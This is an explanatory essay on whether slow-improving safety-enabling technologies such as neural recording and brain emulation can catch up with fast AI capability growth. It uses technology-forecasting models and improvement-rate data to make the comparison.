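# Can Slow-Moving Safety Technologies Catch Up with AI Capability Growth?

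## The question and the technologies it concerns

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe depend on tools that do not yet work well enough, and some of those tools improve slowly. The clearest case is neural recording, the measurement of activity in individual brain cells. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once with electrodes doubles about every five to seven years, while common measures of AI capability double in months. If AI becomes dangerously capable before such a tool is ready, the tool will come too late to serve its purpose.

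The longer doubling time for electrodes, 7.4 years, comes from a 2011 estimate by the neuroscientists Stevenson and Kording. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) found that their prediction had held, and that calcium imaging, which uses a microscope to detect neurons that glow when active, had grown faster. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) puts the doubling time at 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging.

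The AI figure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by the length of tasks the model can handle. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

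### Why neural recording counts as a safety technology

A safety-enabling technology is a tool that some plan for safe AI depends on, though the tool does not itself make AI safe. For example, anyone who wants to copy a human brain into software will need something like a microscope that records a million neurons, though the microscope does not change how a language model behaves. Similarly, plans that require developers to inspect a model before they release it depend on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

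The case for neural recording starts with humans being the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, cooperate, and usually understand what others mean beyond their literal words. Mineault and colleagues trace these traits to the brain's architecture and the way it learns, and infer that measuring the brain could help engineers build similar traits into machines. They think this might help make AI behave sensibly on unexpected inputs, specify what people want from it, and verify that it works as intended. They do not propose copying every human trait, since people also fight wars and hold prejudices.

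Interest grew as many people came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Foresight Institute, which runs workshops and a grants program in this field, says shorter AGI forecasts led some people to ask whether they could speed up neurotechnology enough for it to arrive before AGI.

### Three routes from the brain to safer AI

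The most modest route uses brain data to train or check AI systems. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* gives the example of a person who spends 30 minutes answering questions on a computer. A brain-computer interface, which reads neural activity and passes it to a computer, would capture some of the thinking behind the answers, while a keyboard captures only the answers. Developers could train a model to imitate both the answers and part of the brain signal. They could also use the signal as richer feedback than a yes or no when a person judges an AI's output, or as extra evidence about what the person values.

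The hope is that a model would learn to think about a question somewhat as a person does, instead of learning a shortcut that produces the same words. Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to be most useful where labels are hard to get: moral judgments, skills people cannot explain, and states such as malice or sycophancy that may not match outward behavior.

There is little evidence for this yet. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted speech models using functional MRI brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at speech recognition and some other language tasks. But nobody had shown a gain that bears directly on safety. One attempt to adjust large language models using scans of people making moral decisions showed no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

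Brain data also has a cheap alternative, which is asking people. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of other behavior at about 10. In the survey by Mineault and colleagues, the best speech decoding from electrodes reached 13.3 bits per second, text decoding from functional MRI about 7, and functional ultrasound less than 0.1. The best brain recordings therefore provide roughly as much information as behavior, but cost much more. Mineault and colleagues conclude that, to find a niche, brain data must either supply information that behavior cannot reveal or become cheaper per bit. However, this approach may not depend on the slow electrode trend. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* suggests that existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough, though it acknowledges that nobody knows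 what scale or resolution is needed.

A more ambitious route links people to computers to help them keep up with AI. The mild version uses implants to make people smarter, including those who work on AI safety, and the strong version merges humans with AI. Elon Musk argued in 2016 that people already have a digital extension of themselves and lack only a fast enough connection to it. He said that if anyone who wanted a better connection could have one, there would be no separate AI to fear, "because we are the AI collectively." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also favored a merge.

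*Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* notes that it is unclear what merging would mean, and that the idea is unpopular among safety researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that people with implants could compete with pure AI. The engineering is also much harder than for the first route. Neuralink, a company founded by Musk, showed a monkey playing a video game through a 1,024-electrode implant in April 2021, but serious enhancement would take breakthroughs in materials and surgery.

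The third route is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because it has learned the text rather than the brain that produced it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

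Emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, a record of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. The activity record shows how neurons behave, which the wiring alone does not reveal, and researchers can test the finished model against it. No method has yet captured every electrical pulse of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, but they expect recordings of single cells in those brains to stay limited "for the foreseeable future."

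### Eth's argument for emulation first

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways AGI might arrive. Programmers might build it from scratch, borrow features of the brain's design without copying any particular brain (which Eth calls neuromorphic AGI), or emulate a particular person.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous of the three. It would be as messy as a brain, and so hard to align with any chosen set of values, but it would lack the compassion an emulated person would have. Eth agrees, but they disagree about whether emulations or AGI built from scratch should come first. Bostrom leaned toward AGI built from scratch. He reasoned that a design free of the brain's constraints will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity has to survive its arrival at some point,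 and developing emulations first would only add a second dangerous transition.

Eth replies that the added transition is fairly mild and makes the other transition safer. An emulation of a decent person starts out with human values, so nobody has to define fairness in code. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies. A single emulation with roughly human abilities is also unlikely to take over a world of billions of people or to redesign itself very quickly.

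Those emulations could then work on the harder problem. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that they might think about 1,000 times faster than biological humans. They could plan the arrival of from-scratch AGI more carefully and supply far more human feedback for training it. Eth argues that if such a team could not build a safe system, ordinary humans would be even less likely to do so.

This part of the argument depends on who gets emulated first and how the economy develops afterward. Eth expects the first candidates to be more ethical than average, because the public would have a say in choosing them. But in the economy Hanson imagines, market forces favor profitable emulations. Hanson expects such workers to be careful and law-abiding, which helps the argument. But the same economy would be fiercely competitive, and Eth concedes that firms might treat safeguards as luxuries.

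Eth separately argues that only probes on the scale of nanometers, working in large numbers in a living brain, could collect the data an emulation needs. Eth points out that much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than a cell, inside synapses and the branches of neurons, and involves around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signaling chemicals. Electron microscopes can show structures that small only in dead tissue. MRI works on living brains but is too coarse. A patch clamp, a tiny glass electrode, records from only one or a few cells.

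Sandberg and Bostrom had reached the opposite view in 2008. They proposed to scan preserved brains with many automated microscopes, study living neurons in laboratory experiments, and repeatedly refine the model until it behaved correctly. Nobody has settled the matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat the level of detail that an emulation needs as an open empirical question. Slow progress in recording could hold up the whole project if Eth is right, but it is a smaller obstacle than it looks if Sandberg and Bostrom are.

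Faster neuroscience could also backfire by producing neuromorphic AGI first. Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only if the work speeds it up more than neuromorphic AGI, and argues that probes meet this condition because emulation needs them more than neuromorphic AGI does. The argument also relies on the two technologies arriving fairly close together, which they probably would because they share much of their science. A few years' advantage could then decide which came first. From-scratch AGI is more likely to arrive much earlier or much later than both, in which case a few years would not change its place in the order.

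That reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. The language models whose time horizon has been doubling every seven months are from-scratch AI. If their successors reach AGI decades before anyone can emulate a brain, better probes will not be enough to make emulation arrive first.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Eth's proposal is an instance of differential technology development, a wider strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 under a nearly identical name and set it out at greater length in *Superintelligence*, the book that Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit with the concept in *Differential technology development*. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a much older example. In China's Warring States era, followers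 of the philosopher Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account, using low-emission energy as its model. Governments have helped clean technologies advance ahead of dirty ones, which reduced a harm without giving up energy. The same approach could favor defenses against a risky technology, devices that make it safer, or harmless substitutes for it. Whole brain emulation would substitute for from-scratch AGI, at least for a time, while interpretability would make the risky technology itself safer.

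The strategy works only if people can foresee which technologies will raise or lower a risk and can speed up or delay their arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. For neural recording, the second is harder to judge, because extra money may not do much to change an improvement rate that has held for decades.

Eth favored speeding up protective technologies over slowing down risky ones for practical reasons. Far more people work on the risky technologies, so each additional person or dollar should make more difference to the protective ones. Attempts to slow the risky work also face opposition from vested interests and may leave that work to people who care less about safety.

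### What a room of specialists thought in 2023

In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and other specialists met for two hours to ask which kinds of neurotechnology could help align AI with human values. They sorted their ideas into six clusters:

- interfaces that extract human knowledge from the brain
- neurotechnology that enhances people generally
- research into how humans form values
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human thinking with the output of AI
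- whole brain emulation
- interfaces that turn brain activity into a reward signal for training AI

Participants then split into groups to rank the clusters by timeline, cost, feasibility and impact. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that the clusters they expected to have the greatest impact on alignment were also the ones they judged slowest to develop and least feasible. The exception was cyborgism, which participants also thought would be slow and difficult, but from which they expected less benefit.

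The definitions make this result more interesting. The group that ranked impact had to assume that each approach would succeed, and to ignore how long it would take. The group that ranked timelines had to assume that the neuroscience would go very well. So participants did not rate an approach as less useful because it would come late, or as slow because the science might fail.

Still, these rankings are quick opinions about six broad categories. People chose their own groups, and each group ranked one variable, so a pattern in the results could reflect the views of only a few people. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organizers quickly ranked that variable themselves and advised readers to treat the ranking with caution. The workshop is weak evidence about how long anything will take, though it is decent evidence that people in the field worried about timing.

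Neurotechnology depends on hardware, which has historically improved more slowly than software. Implants must be safe and last in the body, and they need ethical review and regulatory approval. Electrodes also damage tissue, and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the ratio of damaged to recorded cells as far too high for recording a whole brain. In Foresight Institute's *BCIs for AI alignment* (2023), a group at a later workshop on emulation listed scarce human data, limited funding and a lack of testable hypotheses as further obstacles.

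### Two meanings of "catch up"

A slow technology can catch up with AI in two different senses. In the first, it has to reach a fixed level of performance (its threshold) before AI gains the capability that the technology is meant to constrain (the deadline). Emulation is an example, because the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons however capable AI becomes. A technology that improves by 10% a year can reach a fixed threshold in time without ever improving as fast as AI, if it starts close enough or the deadline is far enough away.

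In the other sense, the requirement rises as AI improves, so the tool has to keep pace. Enhancing people so that they stay ahead of AI is a requirement of this kind, since an implant that was good enough for one generation of models may be useless against the next. If the requirement keeps growing faster than the tool improves, a head start only delays the point at which the tool falls behind permanently.

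Many proposals combine fixed and moving requirements. A brain signal that indicates whether a person approves of a model's answer might need only a certain fixed quality. But if the model starts producing work that the person cannot judge, the requirement changes, and a cleaner signal of approval does not help. Thresholds can also be gradual. Functional MRI already yields useful results at a resolution of about a millimeter, which is far too coarse to see single neurons, whereas half a brain emulation may be worth very little.

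### Improvement rates and doubling times

Comparing technologies requires a common way to express speed. The improvement rate is the percentage by which performance, or performance per dollar, rises each year. The doubling time is the number of years that performance takes to double at that rate. Either one gives the other. If the rate is r, written as a decimal, and the doubling time is T years, then growing by a factor of (1 + r) every year for T years must double the starting value:

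(1 + r)^T = 2

Solving for each quantity gives:

r = 2^(1/T) − 1

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For electrode recording, with a doubling time of 5.2 years, r is 2^(1/5.2) − 1, or about 14% a year. The table uses the same formula for the other figures and also shows how much each measure would grow in five years if its rate held.

| Measure | Source | Doubling time | Improvement rate per year | Growth over five years |
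|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | Stevenson and Kording's estimate | 7.4 years | 10% | 1.6 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | Mineault and colleagues | 5.2 years | 14% | 1.9 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | Mineault and colleagues | 1.6 years | 54% | 8.7 times |
| AI time horizon | METR | 7 months | 228% | 380 times |

For slow growth, dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time in years. At 14% a year, the result is 5 years, which is close to the exact answer. The method fails for fast growth. At 228% a year, it gives under four months, but the correct doubling time is seven months.

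We can use the rates to calculate how long each technology takes to improve by a given factor. Electrode recording that doubles every 5.2 years takes about 17 years to improve tenfold, and imaging that doubles every 1.6 years takes a little over 5. The last column does not show that AI is moving 200 times as fast as neural recording in any useful sense, because neurons and hours of work are different units. Recording twice as many neurons may bring a tool much less than twice as close to being useful, or much more.

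## How rates of technological improvement are measured and projected

Each doubling time in the table above comes from a performance curve, a record of how one measure of a technology's performance or cost changes with time or cumulative production. To build one, a researcher decides what function the technology performs, chooses a measure of how well it does so, and collects values for as many years as records allow, adjusting prices for inflation.

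*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) measured the delivery of recorded music and video by how many albums or video clips one dollar could deliver. If internet service costs $5 a month for each megabit per second of speed, $5 buys the delivery of up to 2,592,000 megabits in a 30-day month. An hour-long album takes up about 2,281 megabits before compression, so each dollar delivers about 227 albums. Compressing the files to a tenth of their size raises the figure to about 2,270. For a compact disc sent by post, the same measure is one divided by the postage in dollars.

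If Benson and Magee had counted megabits per dollar instead, their curve would not have shown any of the improvements in compression, and they could not have compared the internet with the post. The choice of measure also affects when a technology becomes good enough. A five-minute video clip is about 29 times as large as the album before compression, so the same connection delivers only eight clips per dollar. As internet service gets cheaper, albums per dollar and clips per dollar rise at the same rate, but clips reach any given number per dollar years later.

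A good measure should also keep its meaning over time, but many do not. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and ran into this problem repeatedly. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same from decade to decade, but generating it more cleanly costs extra, which appears on a cost curve as a lack of progress. The problem is worse for television sets, because a modern set does far more than an old one at the same price. The number of neurons recorded at once has a similar weakness, since it leaves out how long an implant lasts and how much tissue it damages.

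### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law extends the idea to any technology: cost falls, or performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. For cost, the formula is

p(t) = p(0) e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is negative if the cost is falling. For a measure of performance Q that rises over time, it becomes

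Q(t) = Q(0) e^(kt)

If performance means output per dollar, k equals −μ. The exponent k is related to the improvement rate r in the previous section by r = e^k − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. When improvement is slow, k and r are nearly equal, so an exponent of 0.10 means growth of 10.5% a year. The gap is larger at high rates. Researchers in this field often quote the exponent itself as a percentage, so a reported 65% can mean growth of 92% a year.

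Wright's law uses production in place of time. In a 1936 study of aircraft, T. P. Wright found that the cost of each unit fell by a constant percentage whenever cumulative production doubled. In symbols,

c(y) = c(1) y^(−α)

where y is the number of units made so far and c(1) is the cost of the first. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical reported value for this factor, which means that the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, suspect that the early studies behind this figure used an unrepresentative sample.

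The two laws look quite different, but they give the same answer whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If production so far grows as y(t) = y(0) e^(gt), putting this into Wright's law gives

c(t) = c(0) e^(−αgt)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law implies Moore's law, with cost changing at rate μ = −αg, where α is the Wright's law exponent. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. Solar panels show how closely it can hold. Lafond and colleagues estimated that α was 0.38 and g was 0.318. Their product, 0.121, matches the rate at which the price fell.

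A technology with a steep Wright curve can still improve slowly. The cost of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, fell by about 69% with each doubling of cumulative production, compared with 23% for solar panels. But cumulative production of the solvent took about 30 years to double, so the cost fell by only 4% a year.

Even erratic production does little to distinguish the two laws, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if production grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth of the running total fluctuates only about 22% as much as the growth of production itself. On a chart, the total is then hard to tell from a steady exponential.

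### How fast technologies improve

Rates of change vary enormously across the cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected. The table gives some of their estimates, with the exponents converted to yearly changes and halving times.

| Technology | Years of data | Exponent μ | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months |
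| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 7 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | −0.05 | −5% | 14 years |
| Primary aluminum | 40 | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | Cost rose |

Thirteen of the 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal cost about as much as it had in 1890. Farmer and Lafond left these thirteen out when they tested their forecasts, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving.

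Christopher Magee and colleagues tracked the performance as well as the cost of 30 technologies over several decades. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report improvement rates of 3% to 65% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so performance doubles about every 22 years at the slow end and every 13 months at the fast end.

Thirty technologies is a small sample, and people tend to keep good records of technologies that are doing well. For most technologies, nobody has kept a consistent record. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate the missing improvement rates from patents.

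Singh and colleagues began by sorting about 5.1 million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into technologies. The US patent office had filed each patent under both an American and an international classification. Where a class in one system shares many patents with a class in the other, the overlap usually corresponds to a recognizable technology. For example, 20,575 patents belonged to both the American class for internal-combustion engines and the corresponding international class. After assigning each patent to only one overlap, they had 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each, which together contained 97% of the patents.

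Singh and colleagues then measured how central each patent was in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Raw scores would be misleading because older patents have had more time to collect citations and citing habits differ between fields. The researchers therefore compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 randomly rewired networks that preserved these features, and ranked the results from 0 to 1 among patents granted in the same year.

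Finally, they used the 30 technologies with measured rates to find a formula linking a technology's average centrality X to its exponent. Leaving out a correction for averaging on a logarithmic scale, the formula is

k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

An average centrality of 0.5 gives an estimated improvement rate of about 16% a year, and 0.6 gives about 29%, so an error of 0.1 in centrality can nearly double the estimate.

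One likely reason that patents predict improvement is spillover. A technology whose patents are central in the patent network probably borrows more from advances elsewhere, or depends on other technologies that are improving fast. The number of patents in a technology, a rough proxy for research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates, but more direct evidence is needed to tell whether spending changes a rate.

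The estimates ran from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The average was 19%, but more than 60% of technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year, so they took over five and a half years to double in performance. Almost 83% improved by less than 25%. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improved faster than integrated chips, whose rate was 36.5%, and most of the very fastest were kinds of software. Candles, handles and hammocks were among the slowest. Electrode recording, at 10% to 14% a year, is unremarkable among these technologies.

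The highest estimate describes much faster growth than METR's seven-month doubling time for AI, although the two figures look similar. Singh and colleagues define their rate as the exponent k, and an exponent of 2.288 would mean nearly tenfold growth every year. METR's doubling time implies growth of 228% a year, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.19.

Rates estimated this way are informative but could be far off for any one technology. A closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the variation, which is impressive for a method that uses no performance data. The highest measured rate was 65%, so every estimate above that is an extrapolation. Most of these higher estimates are for software, where there are few measurements to check them against.

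Another weakness is that the categories are broad. One covers enzymatic reactions for making, detecting and amplifying biological molecules, and its estimated rate is 5.6% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing, which relies on such reactions, fell by more than half each year. Singh and colleagues reply that earlier studies found less variation within technologies than between them. That may be true on average, but for a specific instrument, even a short direct record of its performance is better evidence. The patent estimates are more useful for judging how common fast improvement is, and they suggest it is uncommon.

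### Forecasts with a known margin of error

Knowing a past rate does not reveal how reliably it will continue. Farmer and Lafond addressed this by treating a technology as a random walk with drift. Write y(t) for the logarithm of its cost in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Someone who fits a straight line to the data assumes that the technology returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the setback is permanent, and progress continues from the new position.

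To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and assumed that the same average would continue. If the horizon is τ years, the forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, τ new shocks will arrive. Each adds K² to the expected squared error, for a total of τK². Second, the estimated drift is only an average of m noisy changes, so its own expected squared error is K²/m. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, which multiplies the error by τ and the squared error by τ². Adding the two parts gives

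expected squared error ≈ K² (τ + τ²/m)

There is also a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K has to be estimated too, but it matters only for short records.

With 20 yearly changes on record and a 20-year horizon, the bracket equals 20 + 20, or 40. With only five changes, it equals 20 + 80, or 100. More history shrinks only the second term, so even a perfect estimate of the past rate leaves considerable uncertainty about the future.

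In Farmer and Lafond's data for solar panels, the drift was −0.10, the typical shock was 0.15, and there were 33 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the expected squared error is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. The central forecast is that the price falls to e^(−1), or 37% of its starting level. The 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.54 either side on the logarithmic scale, or from 13% to 106% of the starting price.

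Even this range is too narrow, because shocks in real technologies tend to persist from one year to the next. When Farmer and Lafond accounted for this persistence, the expected squared error nearly doubled. The ten-year range for solar panels then becomes about 9% to 153%, and the typical error is 0.73, or about seven years of average progress. So a forecast that a technology will reach some level in ten years could easily be wrong by most of a decade, even with more than 30 years of data.

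Farmer and Lafond tested the method by using data from before various past dates to forecast later costs that were already known. Using only five yearly changes at a time, they made over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once they had chosen a suitable value for the persistence of shocks. Longer records also reduced the errors about as expected. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

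Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The typical shock, K, was on average about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement exponent. Costs are therefore harder to predict for fast-improving technologies, but the date when a technology will reach a given cost is least certain for the slowest ones. The typical shock is worth about 0.8 years of average progress at an exponent of 0.5, about one year at 0.1, and nearly two years at 0.02.

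Expert judgment is the usual alternative, and Farmer and Lafond recommend using it alongside their method. But experts can share the same biases, and their accuracy is hard to check. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Testing the two laws against each other

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies to compare Wright's law with Moore's. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law still did only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

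An earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues also found that the two laws performed about equally well, though in 2008 Alberth had found Wright's law far superior. Lafond and colleagues took their 51 technologies from published studies, and many were chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so the sample may not represent technology in general. The researchers also had to estimate how much of each product had been made before the records began.

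The choice of law therefore makes little difference to forecasts as long as production keeps growing steadily, but it matters a great deal for policy. A government can speed up a technology by buying it if making more units causes costs to fall, but buying more will achieve less if improvement mainly comes from other sources and simply takes time. A strong correlation between production and cost does not show which is the case, since lower prices also lead people to buy more.

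Singh and colleagues cite evidence that production alone does not drive technological improvement. Some technologies improved quickly before anyone sold them, and others fell exponentially in cost although their patents did not increase exponentially. In a study they cite of military products in the Second World War, production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Many research instruments are made in small numbers with no public record of production, so in practice Moore's law is often the only law available for projecting their improvement.

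### Why some technologies improve slowly

McNerney and colleagues propose that the design of a technology helps determine how fast it improves. In their model, a technology has many components, each with its own cost, and changing one component also changes those that depend on it. An inventor picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and its dependents. The inventor keeps the changes only if they lower the combined cost of those components.

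A component that affects no others might have possible costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its current cost is 0.1, a random attempt has a 10% chance of finding a lower one. Improvements become rarer as the component gets cheaper, because a smaller share of the possible costs is below the current one.

Now suppose that each change affects d components at once, including the one that the inventor picked. The new costs have to be lower in total, so a gain in one component can easily disappear in another. If each component currently costs 0.1, the chance of success is about 2% when d is 2, and only about 0.1% when d is 4. After many attempts, cost follows Wright's law, with the number of attempts in place of production and an exponent of

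α = 1/(γd)

where γ describes how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. Halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to grow by a factor of 2^(γd). When γd is 1, twice as many attempts are enough. When it is 3, inventors need eight times as many, which corresponds to the typical 80% figure for Wright's law. At 6, they need 64 times as many. Surprisingly, the number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

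In real designs, some components are connected to more parts than others. A component can improve when an inventor works on it directly or on another component that affects it. Its progress depends on whichever of these routes changes the fewest components. The technology as a whole eventually improves only as fast as the component for which even the easiest route changes the most components. That component comes to make up most of the remaining cost because the others have become so cheap.

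The number of such bottlenecks also affects how steadily a technology appears to improve. McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs. When four components were equally hard to improve, their setbacks and successes averaged out and the total cost fell smoothly. When one component was much harder to improve than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A long plateau therefore does not prove that such a technology has stopped improving.

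The model fits some known differences between technologies. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines built to carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that process information. The machines' parts have to match each other electrically or mechanically, and they produce side effects such as waste heat. Engineers also make one part do several jobs to keep a machine to a reasonable size. Software has fewer of these constraints, and its designers deliberately keep modules separate. An implanted device seems to resemble Whitney's machines, since extra recording channels can affect its size, wiring and heat all at once.

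Basnet and Magee add a second explanation, which is how performance responds to size. Shrinking transistors made them faster and cheaper and reduced their power use. Other technologies gain much less from a change in scale.

The design model is a simplification. Real inventors use scientific knowledge, learn from past failures, and sometimes redesign the connections between components, which the model holds fixed. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the model by comparing engineers' charts of component dependencies with historical rates of improvement. They acknowledged that γ is hard to measure separately and that nobody has a good count of attempts.

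The model also implies that the yearly rate of improvement stays constant only if effort keeps growing. If inventors make the same number of attempts every year and γd is 3, a cost that halves between year 1 and year 8 will not halve again until year 64. The technologies whose costs fell exponentially without exponential growth in patents are evidence against this implication, unless patents measure effort poorly or ideas from other fields contributed the additional improvement.

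### When a constant rate stops working

Physical limits are the most obvious threat to a constant-rate projection. Nobody can record more than all the neurons in a brain, and a product cannot for long cost less than its materials. A common way to represent a limit is an S-curve, in which performance grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

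k (1 − Q/L)

where L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the technology still grows at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling, it grows at half that rate, and at 90%, at a tenth. Early data therefore reveal almost nothing about where the ceiling is. For a safety-enabling technology, what matters is whether the ceiling lies well above the threshold. If it does, the slowdown will come too late to affect the arrival date much.

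Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves do not describe the long-run performance of whole technologies. They point out that Clayton Christensen, who studied S-curves in the early 1990s, found that the flattening of individual components' performance was specific to particular firms. Rebecca Henderson found that an apparent limit in optical lithography, which prints patterns on chips, did not last. Short stretches of a noisy exponential can also look like S-curves by chance. However, Singh and colleagues define long-run progress by the best performance anyone has achieved with any product, so a switch to a better design counts as continued progress even if the old design has reached its limit. Their argument therefore provides little support for a plan that depends on one particular design.

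Exponential curves can also underestimate progress. Computers have improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

The S-curve has a better record as a description of adoption, meaning how many people use a technology, but even there the forecasts are wide. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, project with 90% confidence that solar power will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050. Adoption can also affect improvement. Once a market is full, yearly production stops growing and cumulative production takes longer to double each time. This is one of the few situations in which Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts. Wright's law predicts that yearly cost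 reductions will shrink, while Moore's law predicts no change.

A switch to a new method can make a projection far too pessimistic. No record of postage rates would have revealed how cheaply people would soon receive music. Benson and Magee's solution was to plot the old and new methods on the same measure and look for the point where they cross. If the new method is currently worse by a factor of F, the crossing comes after

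ln F / (k_new − k_old)

years. A method that starts 100 times worse but improves with an exponent of 0.5 overtakes one with an exponent of 0.1 after about 11.5 years. In Benson and Magee's two cases, music and video, people began adopting internet delivery in large numbers at around the time its performance matched that of the post. The calculation works only if the new method already exists and has a record of its own. Before that, a forecaster can project the old method and allow for the possibility of a switch, but has no data from which to estimate its date.

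## How fast neural recording has improved

Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about two milliseconds. Electrodes and microscopes can both record the activity of individual neurons in a living brain, but they have improved at very different rates and face different obstacles.

### How the two methods work

An electrode in brain tissue detects a nearby neuron's spike as a small change in voltage. It also detects spikes from other nearby neurons, so software has to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. The Utah array, common in human research, is a grid of about a hundred stiff needles with an electrode at each tip. Neuropixels probes, introduced in 2017, carry hundreds or thousands of recording sites along a silicon shank 70 micrometers wide and 20 thick. Musacchio explains in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience,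 15 years later* (2026) that a spike usually reaches several neighboring sites on such a probe, and that the software uses the pattern across them to tell neurons apart.

A probe can be less powerful than its number of sites suggests. Two four-shank Neuropixels 2.0 probes have 10,240 sites between them but can record from only 768 at once. Researchers cover the rest by switching between groups of sites, so they do not observe all the neurons at the same time.

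Calcium imaging detects the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium is present, then film the tissue through a microscope. Many of these microscopes scan a laser beam across the tissue, so the more neurons they cover, the less often they return to each one. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), microscopes that cover 100,000 to one million neurons take fewer than 10 images a second. Some neurons can fire 500 times a second.

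| | Electrodes | Calcium imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons at once | Hundreds to several thousand | Up to about one million in mouse cortex |
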